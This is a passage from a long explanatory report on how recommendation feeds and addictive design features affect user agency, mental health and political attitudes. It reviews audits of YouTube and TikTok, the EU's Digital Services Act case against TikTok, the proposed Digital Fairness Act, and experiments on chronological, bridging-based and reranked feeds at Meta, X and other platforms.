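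These results assume exact knowledge of how preferences change, which no company has. Using a learned model instead made the unpenalised system look much safer than it was, which is the worst kind of error for a safety check. In one test, the model estimated that system's combined score at 7.17, when it was 3.36. The model still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one.

The simulated users were also designed so that a recommender could benefit from manipulating them, since they became more predictable when they had some tastes than when they had others. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this, and wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice.

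### What audits of real feeds can find

Most evidence from real platforms is about what people see. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis of the film-rating site MovieLens, which found that the films the site recommended and the films people engaged with both became less varied over time. They also cite research which found that people's own choices did more than the algorithm to create political echo chambers on Facebook.

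Auditors often use bots, automated accounts that follow a script. The main difficulty is deciding what to compare them with. If a bot watches partisan videos and the platform then recommends more of them, the platform may be steering the account toward partisan content or responding to the choices written into the script.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots first watch the same videos as a real user. One bot then continued with that user's viewing history, while others followed YouTube's recommendations according to fixed rules. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the real user's, and the difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan material. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the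 recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, while those on the home page changed more slowly.

This is strong evidence against the popular claim that YouTube's algorithm leads ordinary viewers towards extremes, at least since the company changed its recommendations in 2019. It is weaker evidence about whether recommendations change people's preferences. The study used bots, which have no preferences to change, so it could measure only what YouTube recommended. The viewing histories came from people who had used recommendations before, so earlier versions of the system may have helped form the preferences that the study treats as those people's own.

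*Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) describes two studies by the human rights organisation Amnesty International that reached a more worrying result. They found that TikTok's feed can draw children who engage with videos about mental health into rabbit holes of depressive and suicidal material. A rabbit hole is an increasingly narrow and sometimes more extreme run of recommendations.

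The two sets of findings are compatible. Hosseinmardi and colleagues examined how partisan YouTube's recommendations were, while Amnesty examined the repetition of distressing subjects on TikTok. A feed that isn't partisan can still harm people by repeating such subjects. Neither study shows that recommendations changed what people wanted, though young people and bereaved parents told Amnesty that TikTok's feed had made teenagers' existing struggles worse. An experiment on X comes closer to showing a lasting change, since people kept following accounts that the ranked feed had led them to.

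Platforms can run much better tests because they can change the feed for some users at random and follow them for months. These tests also carry risks. According to an internal TikTok review reported by Bloomberg, the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from about 10% of users, who served as a control group (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). One of them was a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

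### The Commission's finding on TikTok

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act. Officials told journalists it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommendation system of a major social media platform.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach of Digital Services Act* describes a feedback loop in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is mental health struggles or body image. The Commission says that endless repetition of videos about sadness, isolation or body image can damage mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults.

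The case does not depend on any single video being harmful. Martin reports that investigators deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day". They analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and obtained internal documents and data from the company. One official said the investigators had not really needed access to the exact algorithm.

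The Commission alleges two failures, one of them under Article 34 of the Act, which covers assessing systemic risks. It says TikTok did not adequately assess how its recommendations could lead people into rabbit holes. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok's 2025 risk report acknowledges that repeatedly viewing what TikTok calls "Concentrated Content" can harm well-being even when every video is within the rules. But the report gives one set of ratings to a broad category that also includes extended use and social comparison, and it contains little about what the feed shows people after they first watch such a video.

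The other alleged failure concerns Article 35, which requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. TikTok uses "dispersion" models, meant to avoid a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. It also lets users refresh the feed or mark a video "not interested". Officials said that dispersion does not work, that refreshing helps only briefly, and that "not interested" stops working after a while. According to the Commission's press release, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), this is because the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of a user's choice to see less of something.

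That allegation bears most directly on agency. If a user presses "not interested" and the feed goes back to its old pattern because she lingers on the next sad video, her choice has not taken effect. By comparison, the YouTube bots could change the recommendations beside a video by watching about 30 videos of another kind.

Isola finds a related gap in TikTok's evidence. The company rates the risk that remains after its safeguards as medium, based partly on how many videos it removes for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up, so the number of removals doesn't show whether someone still gets repeated videos on the same theme.

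TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort its platform's architecture and its commitment to safety (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It also said it gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience", the opposite of what the Commission alleges. Outsiders cannot yet settle the disagreement because the Commission is keeping its specific testing methods secret to prevent platforms from gaming them. TikTok has the right to examine the evidence and respond.

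The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. These changes would give users more say over the feed. They would also weaken the feedback loop between the feed and users' tastes, because the system would no longer predict what people want from how long they watch. But the loop would remain, since users' explicit choices can also reflect tastes that the feed helped to create, and the system would still learn from likes unless TikTok gave them less weight too.

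The alleged harm is to mental health, and the evidence concerns sadness and body image, so the case doesn't establish anything about political rabbit holes either. A case about a voter whose feed fills up with one party's videos would need its own evidence of harm.

The finding is the third against TikTok in 2026, after one in February on addictive design and one in July on the protection of minors. It was still preliminary when Dittmer wrote about it on 16 November. If the Commission confirms the finding, it could fine TikTok up to 6% of the company's annual worldwide turnover. According to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*, the Commission says it would rather fix the problem than impose a penalty, and that TikTok has cooperated so far. Proceedings under the Act have no fixed deadline, and the feed can keep using viewing time while they continue.

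## Features that prolong use, and the laws aimed at them

The ranking was only one reason Marta stayed on her video app until midnight. The app also played each clip automatically and never ran out of clips, and it would have done both even if it had shown them in date order. European regulators now treat such features as a separate problem from rabbit holes.

### How the features work

Infinite scroll loads more posts before the user reaches the last one, so the list has no end. A newspaper has a last page, and older websites made readers click to see a second page of results. Both give readers a moment to decide whether to go on, though neither forces them to stop. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user who has had enough stays until an item fails to tempt her. A page break would give her another chance to leave.

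Autoplay starts the next clip if the user does nothing. Instead of choosing to watch each clip, she has to choose to stop, which is harder when she is tired or absorbed.

Notifications bring people back to an app, which makes return visits weaker evidence that they value it. If Marta gets a notification at ten that someone has replied to her, the company has chosen when she visits and given her the reason to do so.

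A streak is a count of consecutive days on which a person has used an app or, on Snapchat, on which two friends have sent each other pictures. One missed day resets the count to zero, so the longer the streak has run, the more a person loses by skipping a day, though the app may be no more useful on day 300 than on day 3. If two people share the streak, the friend loses it too. *A fair digital future at risk*, by EDRi, an association of European digital rights groups, lists streaks alongside infinite scroll and "variable rewards", meaning unpredictable payoffs like those of a slot machine.

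AK Europa's *Digital Fairness Act* describes a study that assessed Instagram and TikTok against 55 questions drawn from research on addictive design and found at least 40 addiction-promoting elements on each. Such features are common on both platforms, but the count does not measure how much any of them adds to people's use. Some are also useful. Autoplay, for example, suits a person who is cooking dinner, and a notification may be how a resident learns of a council meeting.

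### Do people use these apps more than they want to?

The best-known experiment is *Digital Addiction* (2022), by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use in the spring and summer of 2020. The researchers studied their combined use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

In one experiment, researchers offered some participants $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use of certain apps over about three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with the control group. After the payments stopped, it stayed 19 minutes a day lower for the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower for the three weeks after that. This suggests that app use is habit-forming, and that using an app less now makes people want it less later.

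Allcott and colleagues gave other participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps, and did not pay them to use it. This group cut its use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, which suggests imperfect self-control, because people who could stop at will would not need the tool. The researchers fitted an economic model to these responses and to participants' predictions of their own use, and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

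The 31% figure is a model's estimate of how much less people would use these apps if temptation had no effect on them, not the share of users who are addicted. The experiment did not change the apps, so it cannot show which features are responsible. The participants had volunteered for a study of their phone use, which took place in the first months of the pandemic. The 16% figure is more reliable because it comes directly from comparing two randomly assigned groups.

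A voluntary tool, offered to people who had agreed to try it, removed about half of the use attributed in the model to self-control problems. Participants were also partly unaware of these problems, and people who expect to stop on their own see little reason to set a limit.

Some people keep using an app because other people use it too. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth asked American university students how much they would have to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But if other students would deactivate as well, students would on average have paid $28 to have everyone, themselves included, off TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. Much of their reason for staying was to avoid being left out.

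A student in this position may have excellent self-control. She has thought about it, would rather the app did not exist, and keeps it for good reasons. If she blocked it on her own phone, she would miss out while others kept using it. On Frankfurt's account, her decision to stay could be fully autonomous even though her options are bad. Raz's condition of adequate options fits her case better.

Neither experiment isolates a feature, but a few smaller experiments do. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (2025), Brennan Schaffner and colleagues studied 76 American Netflix users and found that turning autoplay off significantly reduced both daily viewing and session length. Participants were split on whether autoplay did more harm than good. A Netflix series is unlike a feed of short clips, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

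*Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (2023), by David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, tested putting a stopping point back. When any of 280 users tried to open an app they had chosen, such as Instagram, they had to wait briefly and then say whether they still wanted to. They gave up 36% of the time. By the sixth week they were also trying to open those apps 37% less often than in the first. These people had installed the tool because they wanted to cut down, so the result is weak evidence of how it would affect people who don't.

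In one experiment, people benefited more from getting notifications in batches than from getting none. For *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Nicholas Fitz and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people to different notification schedules for two weeks. Those who got notifications in three daily batches felt more attentive and more in control of their phones than those who got them as usual. Those who got none had few of these benefits, and felt more anxious and more afraid of missing out.

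There is good evidence that many people use these apps more than they would choose to, and fair evidence that interface features contribute to this overuse. The evidence is poor on how much each feature contributes on a large social feed, where only the companies can easily test this.

### Whether to call it addiction

Allcott and colleagues used "addiction" as economists do, to mean habits combined with self-control problems, whereas doctors use it to mean a disorder with diagnostic criteria. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes addictions that don't involve a drug, such as gambling and gaming disorders, but has no entry for social media.

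ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects to "addictive design". It says that the Commission confuses addiction with attention and could cite no clinical evidence that the features cause addiction. It adds that if the test is "compulsive" or "excessive" use, books and television might fail it too. According to *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act*, TikTok prefers the phrase "persuasive design" and argues that the science is still evolving and that screen time alone is a poor measure of harm.

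Critics are right that calling an ordinary evening of scrolling an addiction overstates what researchers have found. It also gives companies the defense that their users are not ill. But the agency requirement does not depend on a diagnosis. If people accept a limit when offered one, and then use an app less, they had been spending more time on it than they wanted. Critics also compare apps to books, and a reader who stays up with a novel may have the same problem, but a regulator would need evidence that readers want limits and that some removable feature of the book keeps them from sticking to those limits.

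### What EU law already requires

Several European measures now touch these features, and only some of them are law. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it asks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | No deceptive or manipulative interfaces on online platforms | Law |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Very large platforms assess and reduce systemic risks, including from design | Law |
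| Commission guidelines on minors, July 2025 | Streaks, autoplay and push notifications off by default for children | Guidance, not binding |
| KIDS Act | Protection of children online, including from addictive design | Proposed September 2026 |
| Digital Fairness Act | A ban on manipulative interfaces, and an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use | Proposed November 2026 |

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act seems the natural tool against autoplay and endless feeds, although it names neither. It forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Autoplay arguably impairs that ability. The article singles out three other practices for possible guidance: making one choice more prominent than another, asking again after a user has already chosen,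 and making a service harder to leave than to join.

Article 25 also has a large exception for practices covered by the EU's data protection law or by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a broad consumer law from 2005 (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Much of what a company does to keep customers is a commercial practice, so lawyers can argue that the article covers little. It also leaves out services that are not online platforms, such as Netflix.

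In February 2026, the Commission acted against TikTok's design as a systemic risk. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports the preliminary finding that TikTok "rewards" users with new content through infinite scroll and could push them into "autopilot mode". The Commission considered TikTok's safeguards, including its screen-time limits, insufficient and wanted the company to change the app's design. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said the company would challenge them by every available means.

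In November the finding was still preliminary, so there was no decision for a court to review. Until there is one, other platforms will not know how far the duty to reduce risks extends to an interface that breaks no specific rule.

For children, the Commission's recommendations include disabling streaks, "read receipts", autoplay and push notifications by default, and removing persuasive features aimed mainly at engagement, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*.

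Kitson (2026) reports in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* that the Commission proposed the KIDS Act in September 2026, along with plans to bar children under 13 from social media and to make companies keep their platforms safe for minors. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that would create duties. Before then, the idea had appeared in documents such as the European Parliament's December 2023 resolution, which proposed a digital "right not to be disturbed", according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2025).

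### The off switch

The Commission published the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and it would cover any business selling to EU consumers, whether or not it runs a platform. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have not yet taken positions.

Consumer law protects people's "transactional decisions", a term that suggests purchases. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposal explicitly includes the decision to continue using a service. This change matters a great deal for feeds, because Marta's two hours would then count even though she paid nothing.

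The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would change references to the old directive in other EU laws into references to the new regulation. The exception in Article 25 of the Digital Services Act would presumably change in the same way. As a side effect, the more clearly consumer law covers time spent on a feed, the less of it Article 25 could cover. Lawmakers would need to settle which authority acts when both laws seem to apply.

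According to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Article 17 recognises that autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI can encourage compulsive or excessive use. It mainly requires companies to let users turn such features off. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, writes that this requirement covers features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would do so. A company therefore could not avoid the requirement by saying it never intended the effect. The Commission could update the rules without a new law.

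The Commission considered going further and requiring companies to switch such features off by default for everyone. Its impact assessment rejected this, partly over concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had asked for that default. It wanted features that encourage people to spend time or money to stay off until users explicitly choose them, with one clearly visible way to turn them off again.

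Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi, argues that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves against practices that companies deliberately design and test. She compares the likely result to cookie banners, where companies made the consent process difficult and people then blamed the law. She also notes that, among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in. This figure is weak evidence of what the public wants, because people choose whether to answer consultations and it leaves out everyone who opposed action.

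The Commission's concern for the consumer experience is partly justified. Although some people use autoplay half-heartedly, the Netflix study found that others are happy with it, and some of these would never find the setting to turn it back on if it were off by default. People tend to keep whichever default they are given, so keeping it doesn't show that they want it.

The business-model reason is weaker. If most users valued these features, most would turn them on, and a company would lose little by having to ask. A large loss would suggest that much of the use depended on people not making a choice. The experiments also support EDRi's position here. A switch helps people who know they have a problem and look for a remedy, but Allcott and colleagues found that people are partly unaware of theirs. A student also cannot use a switch to escape the trap in Bursztyn and colleagues' study, because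 it depends on what everyone else does. A default that applied to everyone might weaken the trap, though nobody has tested this.

The cookie-banner comparison is only partly fair, because the proposal includes a safeguard against the same outcome. According to Sibony and colleagues' overview of the text, Article 29 bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. Hiding a switch six menus deep should violate that ban. But someone would still have to bring a case, and a company can make the switch easy to find while making the app unpleasant to use with the feature off.

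The proposal also does not make clear whether a company that offers the switch could still violate Article 10, which prohibits manipulative interfaces in general. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the text to say that a feature covered by Article 17 can break that prohibition even when users can turn it off. Without such a clause, a company could cite the off switch as proof that everyone who leaves autoplay on has chosen it.

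DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on the Digital Services Act, has a more basic objection to rules about single decisions. It describes infinite scroll and autoplay as designed to wear people down and to shape their behaviour and goals over time. Marta might not be able to name any decision that the app distorted, even though she spent two years of evenings on it. A duty to offer a switch treats the matter as a single choice by someone who already knows what she would prefer.

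If the proposal passes as written, it would apply twelve months after entering into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for the most widespread infringements.

### American lawsuits and state laws

In the United States, much of the pressure has come from private lawsuits. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their apps, in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to them as a child. TikTok had avoided the trial by settling, as Stokel-Walker mentions. Such a verdict concerns one person's injury and does not order other companies to change anything, though they can infer from it what the next jury might decide.

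In 2024, California and New York also passed laws that forbid platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent and restrict notifications at night. NetChoice, a trade association, challenged the California law as a violation of free speech. A federal judge blocked the law's limits on notifications but let its rules on feeds stand. In September 2025, an appeals court largely agreed about the feeds, reasoning that whether a personalised feed counts as the platform's own expression depends on how that feed works.

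The two states define an addictive feed mainly by personalisation, meaning that it uses information about the user or her device to select or order posts. A feed that shows posts in date order from accounts she follows can therefore scroll endlessly and autoplay every video without counting as addictive. Article 17 of the European proposal would require an off switch for both of those features, but might not require one for the personalised ranking that the American laws target.

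## What changing the feed does to political attitudes

The California and New York laws treat a chronological feed as safer for minors than a personalised one. Researchers have switched adults from personalised to chronological feeds to see whether this changes their politics. Others have replaced a platform's ranking with new ones they wrote themselves.

Most of these experiments measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Participants typically rate each party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Some experiments also measure opinions on policies and news events, which can shift even if feelings about the parties do not.

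### Turning the ranking off at Meta

For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to replace the ranked feeds of a random group of consenting users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, during the US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their attitudes and polarization did not detectably change.

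A companion experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds for three months. Princeton SPIA (2023) reports that participants saw much less political news and clicked on less of it, but that here too their polarization and political attitudes stayed the same.

The Meta experiment by Guess and colleagues had enough participants to detect an average change in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations. That is a tiny change for one person, but some of the new rankings that researchers have tried since then have had effects of about that size, which the Meta experiment could have missed.

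A later dispute concerned the ranked feed used as the comparison. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in date order. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. A considerable part of the ranked feed's advantage may therefore have come from the emergency changes. According to Courthouse News, an independent observer of the original study said that Facebook had publicly acknowledged changing its algorithm, but the researchers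 had not discussed this widely.

The dispute is about what people saw, so it does not overturn the finding that their attitudes stayed the same. It does narrow the finding, because for part of the experiment the comparison was with a ranking that Meta had adjusted to show less misinformation than usual. The experiment also took place near the end of a campaign, when many voters had already made up their minds.

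### Turning the ranking on at X

Guess and colleagues removed ranking for people who were used to it, but did not test the effect of introducing it. In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed, "For You", and "Following", which showed posts from followed accounts in date order. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to test both adding and removing ranking, without X's help.

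In July 2023, the polling company YouGov recruited their main sample of 4,965 active X users in the United States. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the feed in date order. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some people therefore switched feeds, while others who had started on the same feed stayed on it. The table shows the difference between these two groups in percentage points.

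| Outcome | Switching the ranking on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritising issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calling the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacking a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

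Only the effects of switching the ranking on are statistically significant. Switching it on moved a combined index of all the questions about policies and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Neither switch changed people's party loyalties or their affective polarization.

About three times as many participants started on the ranked feed as started in date order, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching it off more precisely than the effect of switching it on. A small sample therefore does not explain why switching off had no effect.

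The accounts people follow offer a better explanation. Suppose Marta has always used X in date order and now switches to the ranked feed.

1. The ranked feed shows her posts from accounts she does not follow. Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to capture both versions of some participants' feeds. The ranked version had 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in it, and liberal posts about 3%.
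2. She follows some of the accounts she discovers. Participants who switched the ranking on became more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets.
3. Those accounts now appear in her date-order feed too. By the end, the date-order feeds of people who had switched the ranking on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never left date order.
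4. If she later switches the ranking off, she still follows the same accounts and still sees their posts.

Switching off the ranked feed therefore doesn't return Marta to the feed she had before. The same thing may have happened at Meta, where people who got a date-order feed in 2020 had probably found many of the pages they followed through years of ranked feeds.

This explanation fits the data well, but the experiment did not prove it. The researchers did not randomly assign people accounts to follow, so they cannot show that the new accounts caused the change in opinion. Participants had also chosen their own starting feeds. As Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge, people who had opted for date order might want more control than others do, and might react differently to the same posts. The results held when the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and education, but this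 could not account for traits they had not measured.

The shift also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to settle this. The direction of the shift is specific to X in the summer of 2023, under the ranking and owner it had then. A platform that favoured liberal activists might move people the other way.

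The absence of any effect on polarization is a little surprising, since Milli and colleagues found earlier that year that the political tweets selected by Twitter's ranking algorithm made readers feel worse about the other side. But the researchers asked about each tweet right after people read it. Such reactions may fade within hours, or may add little to a dislike people have held for years.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

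*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. The researchers altered video recommendations to create the filter bubbles and rabbit holes that critics fear. According to the University of Pennsylvania, participants watched videos on a custom-built interface for an average of 23 minutes and then answered questions about their views. The altered recommendations had little effect on their political beliefs.

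This is good evidence that one evening of slanted recommendations does not convert people, but much weaker evidence about the effect of two years of them. If a ranking has lasting effects through follows and subscriptions, an experiment on a separate site would also miss most of those effects, because it leaves viewers' YouTube accounts unchanged.

### Moving hostile posts down

Replacing an engagement ranking with date order changes the amount of politics, the sources and the tone all at once, and their effects may cancel each other out. It also gives the most space to whoever posts most often. A more precise experiment changes one kind of post and leaves the rest of the feed alone.

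Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested reranking on X with 1,256 American users in the summer of 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed and sent it to the researchers' server before it appeared on the screen. According to the preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a large language model then checked each political post for eight features, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence, and opposition to working with the other party. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and about a tenth of the posts in an average participant's feed met that threshold.

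In one experiment, the extension moved each hostile post down by position × score × 10 places. A post in third place with five of the eight features therefore dropped 150 places. Participants could still find these posts if they scrolled far enough, but they saw 91% fewer hostile posts than the control group. In a parallel experiment, the extension inserted extra hostile posts from the participant's own political side, which raised exposure by 23%.

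After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first, a range of plausible values, runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Short surveys inside the feed also showed changes in anger and sadness while people were reading, but these had disappeared by the end.

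Cooling people's feelings took far fewer posts than warming them. The extension cooled them in one experiment by inserting an average of 11 posts a day, and warmed them by a similar amount in the other by demoting 85 a day. The inserted posts were among the most hostile available, which may explain the difference. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that someone could make users more hostile without changing much of their feed.

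These results help reconcile the earlier ones. Science Media Centre Spain quotes an outside expert who said that changing a feed's ideological mix often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect. The expert also cautioned that the experiment took place in the most heated phase of an election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics. Piccardi and colleagues excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political, and they measured the main effect only a day after the week ended.

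### How bridging-based ranking works

A platform that moves hostile posts down still has to decide what to show instead. One option is bridging-based ranking, which favours posts valued by people who usually disagree with each other. X's Community Notes, which lets users add context to misleading posts, relies on the same idea, and Meta has used bridging as a signal for ranking comments.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, describe a version called Diverse Approval, which works as follows.

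1. The system regularly collects new posts from a fixed list of sources, such as news media with little political slant, civil society organisations and elected politicians.
2. It picks out the posts about political or social issues.
3. A language model scores each of these from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican would find it, and does the same for an average Democrat.
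4. The lower of the two scores becomes the post's bridging score. A post needs at least 3 to qualify, and those with higher scores are more likely to be used.
5. When somebody opens their feed, the system swaps the political posts in it for qualifying ones. If fewer than 15% of the posts were political to begin with, it adds more.

The fourth step, taking the lower of the two parties' scores, has the most effect. Suppose a candidate's insult to an opponent scores 5 with one party and 2 with the other, while an explanation of each party's school policy scores 3 and 4. Both posts average 3.5, but the insult gets a bridging score of 2 and is left out, while the explanation gets a 3 and qualifies. In an engagement formula, one side's enthusiasm can make up for the other side's disgust, and the disgust may even help the post if it produces replies. Using the lower score prevents both effects.

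Diverse Approval uses a language model to predict whether Republicans and Democrats would approve of a post. The researchers did not systematically check these predictions against the opinions of real Republicans and Democrats, so the system may partly reflect the model's stereotypes of each party. Using ratings from real readers would avoid this problem, but a new post could not be scored until readers had rated it.

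Bridging can also push down posts that matter politically. A true and important post can score badly because one party does not want to hear it, and a small minority's grievance may interest neither party's average voter. A post by the mother who would have to cross town if the school closed could lose its place in the feed to a pleasant post about the school's history. Under the critical model of democracy, that would be a serious failure.

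### Five rankings over six months

Diverse Approval was one of five rankings tested in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Three came from a competition judged by a panel of researchers, and the project's team chose the other two. The experiment ran on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, through a browser extension like the one Piccardi and colleagues used. The team randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the rankings or to a control group with an unchanged feed.

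| Ranking | What it did | Change in affective polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments whose wording showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of liberals or conservatives | Not significant |
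| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties' voters would probably value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 |

Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on the thermometer. Participants felt warmer towards the other side and slightly cooler towards their own. They also became a little more trusting of people in general. Their news knowledge, well-being, empathy with opponents and support for political violence did not change significantly.

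Two of the rankings had "bridging" in their names but scored a post's wording. Only Diverse Approval estimated what both parties would value, and it had no significant effect of its own. The experiment therefore gives little direct support to ranking by approval across party lines. It does not show that bridging fails, because there were too few participants to tell whether any ranking worked better than another.

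The overall effect is small, and the statistical evidence for it is modest. The result passed the usual 5% threshold, but the team had registered ten primary outcomes, and the more outcomes a study tests, the more likely one of them is to pass by chance. All five estimates pointed the same way, which supports the result. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 3,739 answered the final survey, though the team found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups.

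Stray and colleagues point out that American affective polarization has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year, so a 1.5-degree reduction would undo two and a half years of the increase. They expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking, because the extension did not work on phones, less polarized users would share less polarizing material, and politicians and journalists would adapt what they post. These reasons are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. Politicians might also learn to write bland posts that score well.

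Participants spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. These small changes suggest that a company could try such a ranking without losing much business, and the increase on X suggests that its existing ranking did not maximize the time people spent there.

Users reported a worse experience, however. An index covering things like meaningful connections, useful information and upsetting posts fell by 0.038 standard deviations, slightly more than polarization improved. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the team may not have tested the rankings enough with users, or that news about the other side may simply be a bit depressing.

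Another possible explanation is that people had less agency over what they saw. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline in experience, and both inserted posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic only reordered existing posts, and it reduced polarization without a significant decline in experience. But Diverse Approval also inserted posts, and the team does not single it out for a worse experience, so insertion cannot be the whole explanation.

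### A Bluesky feed with fewer extreme voices

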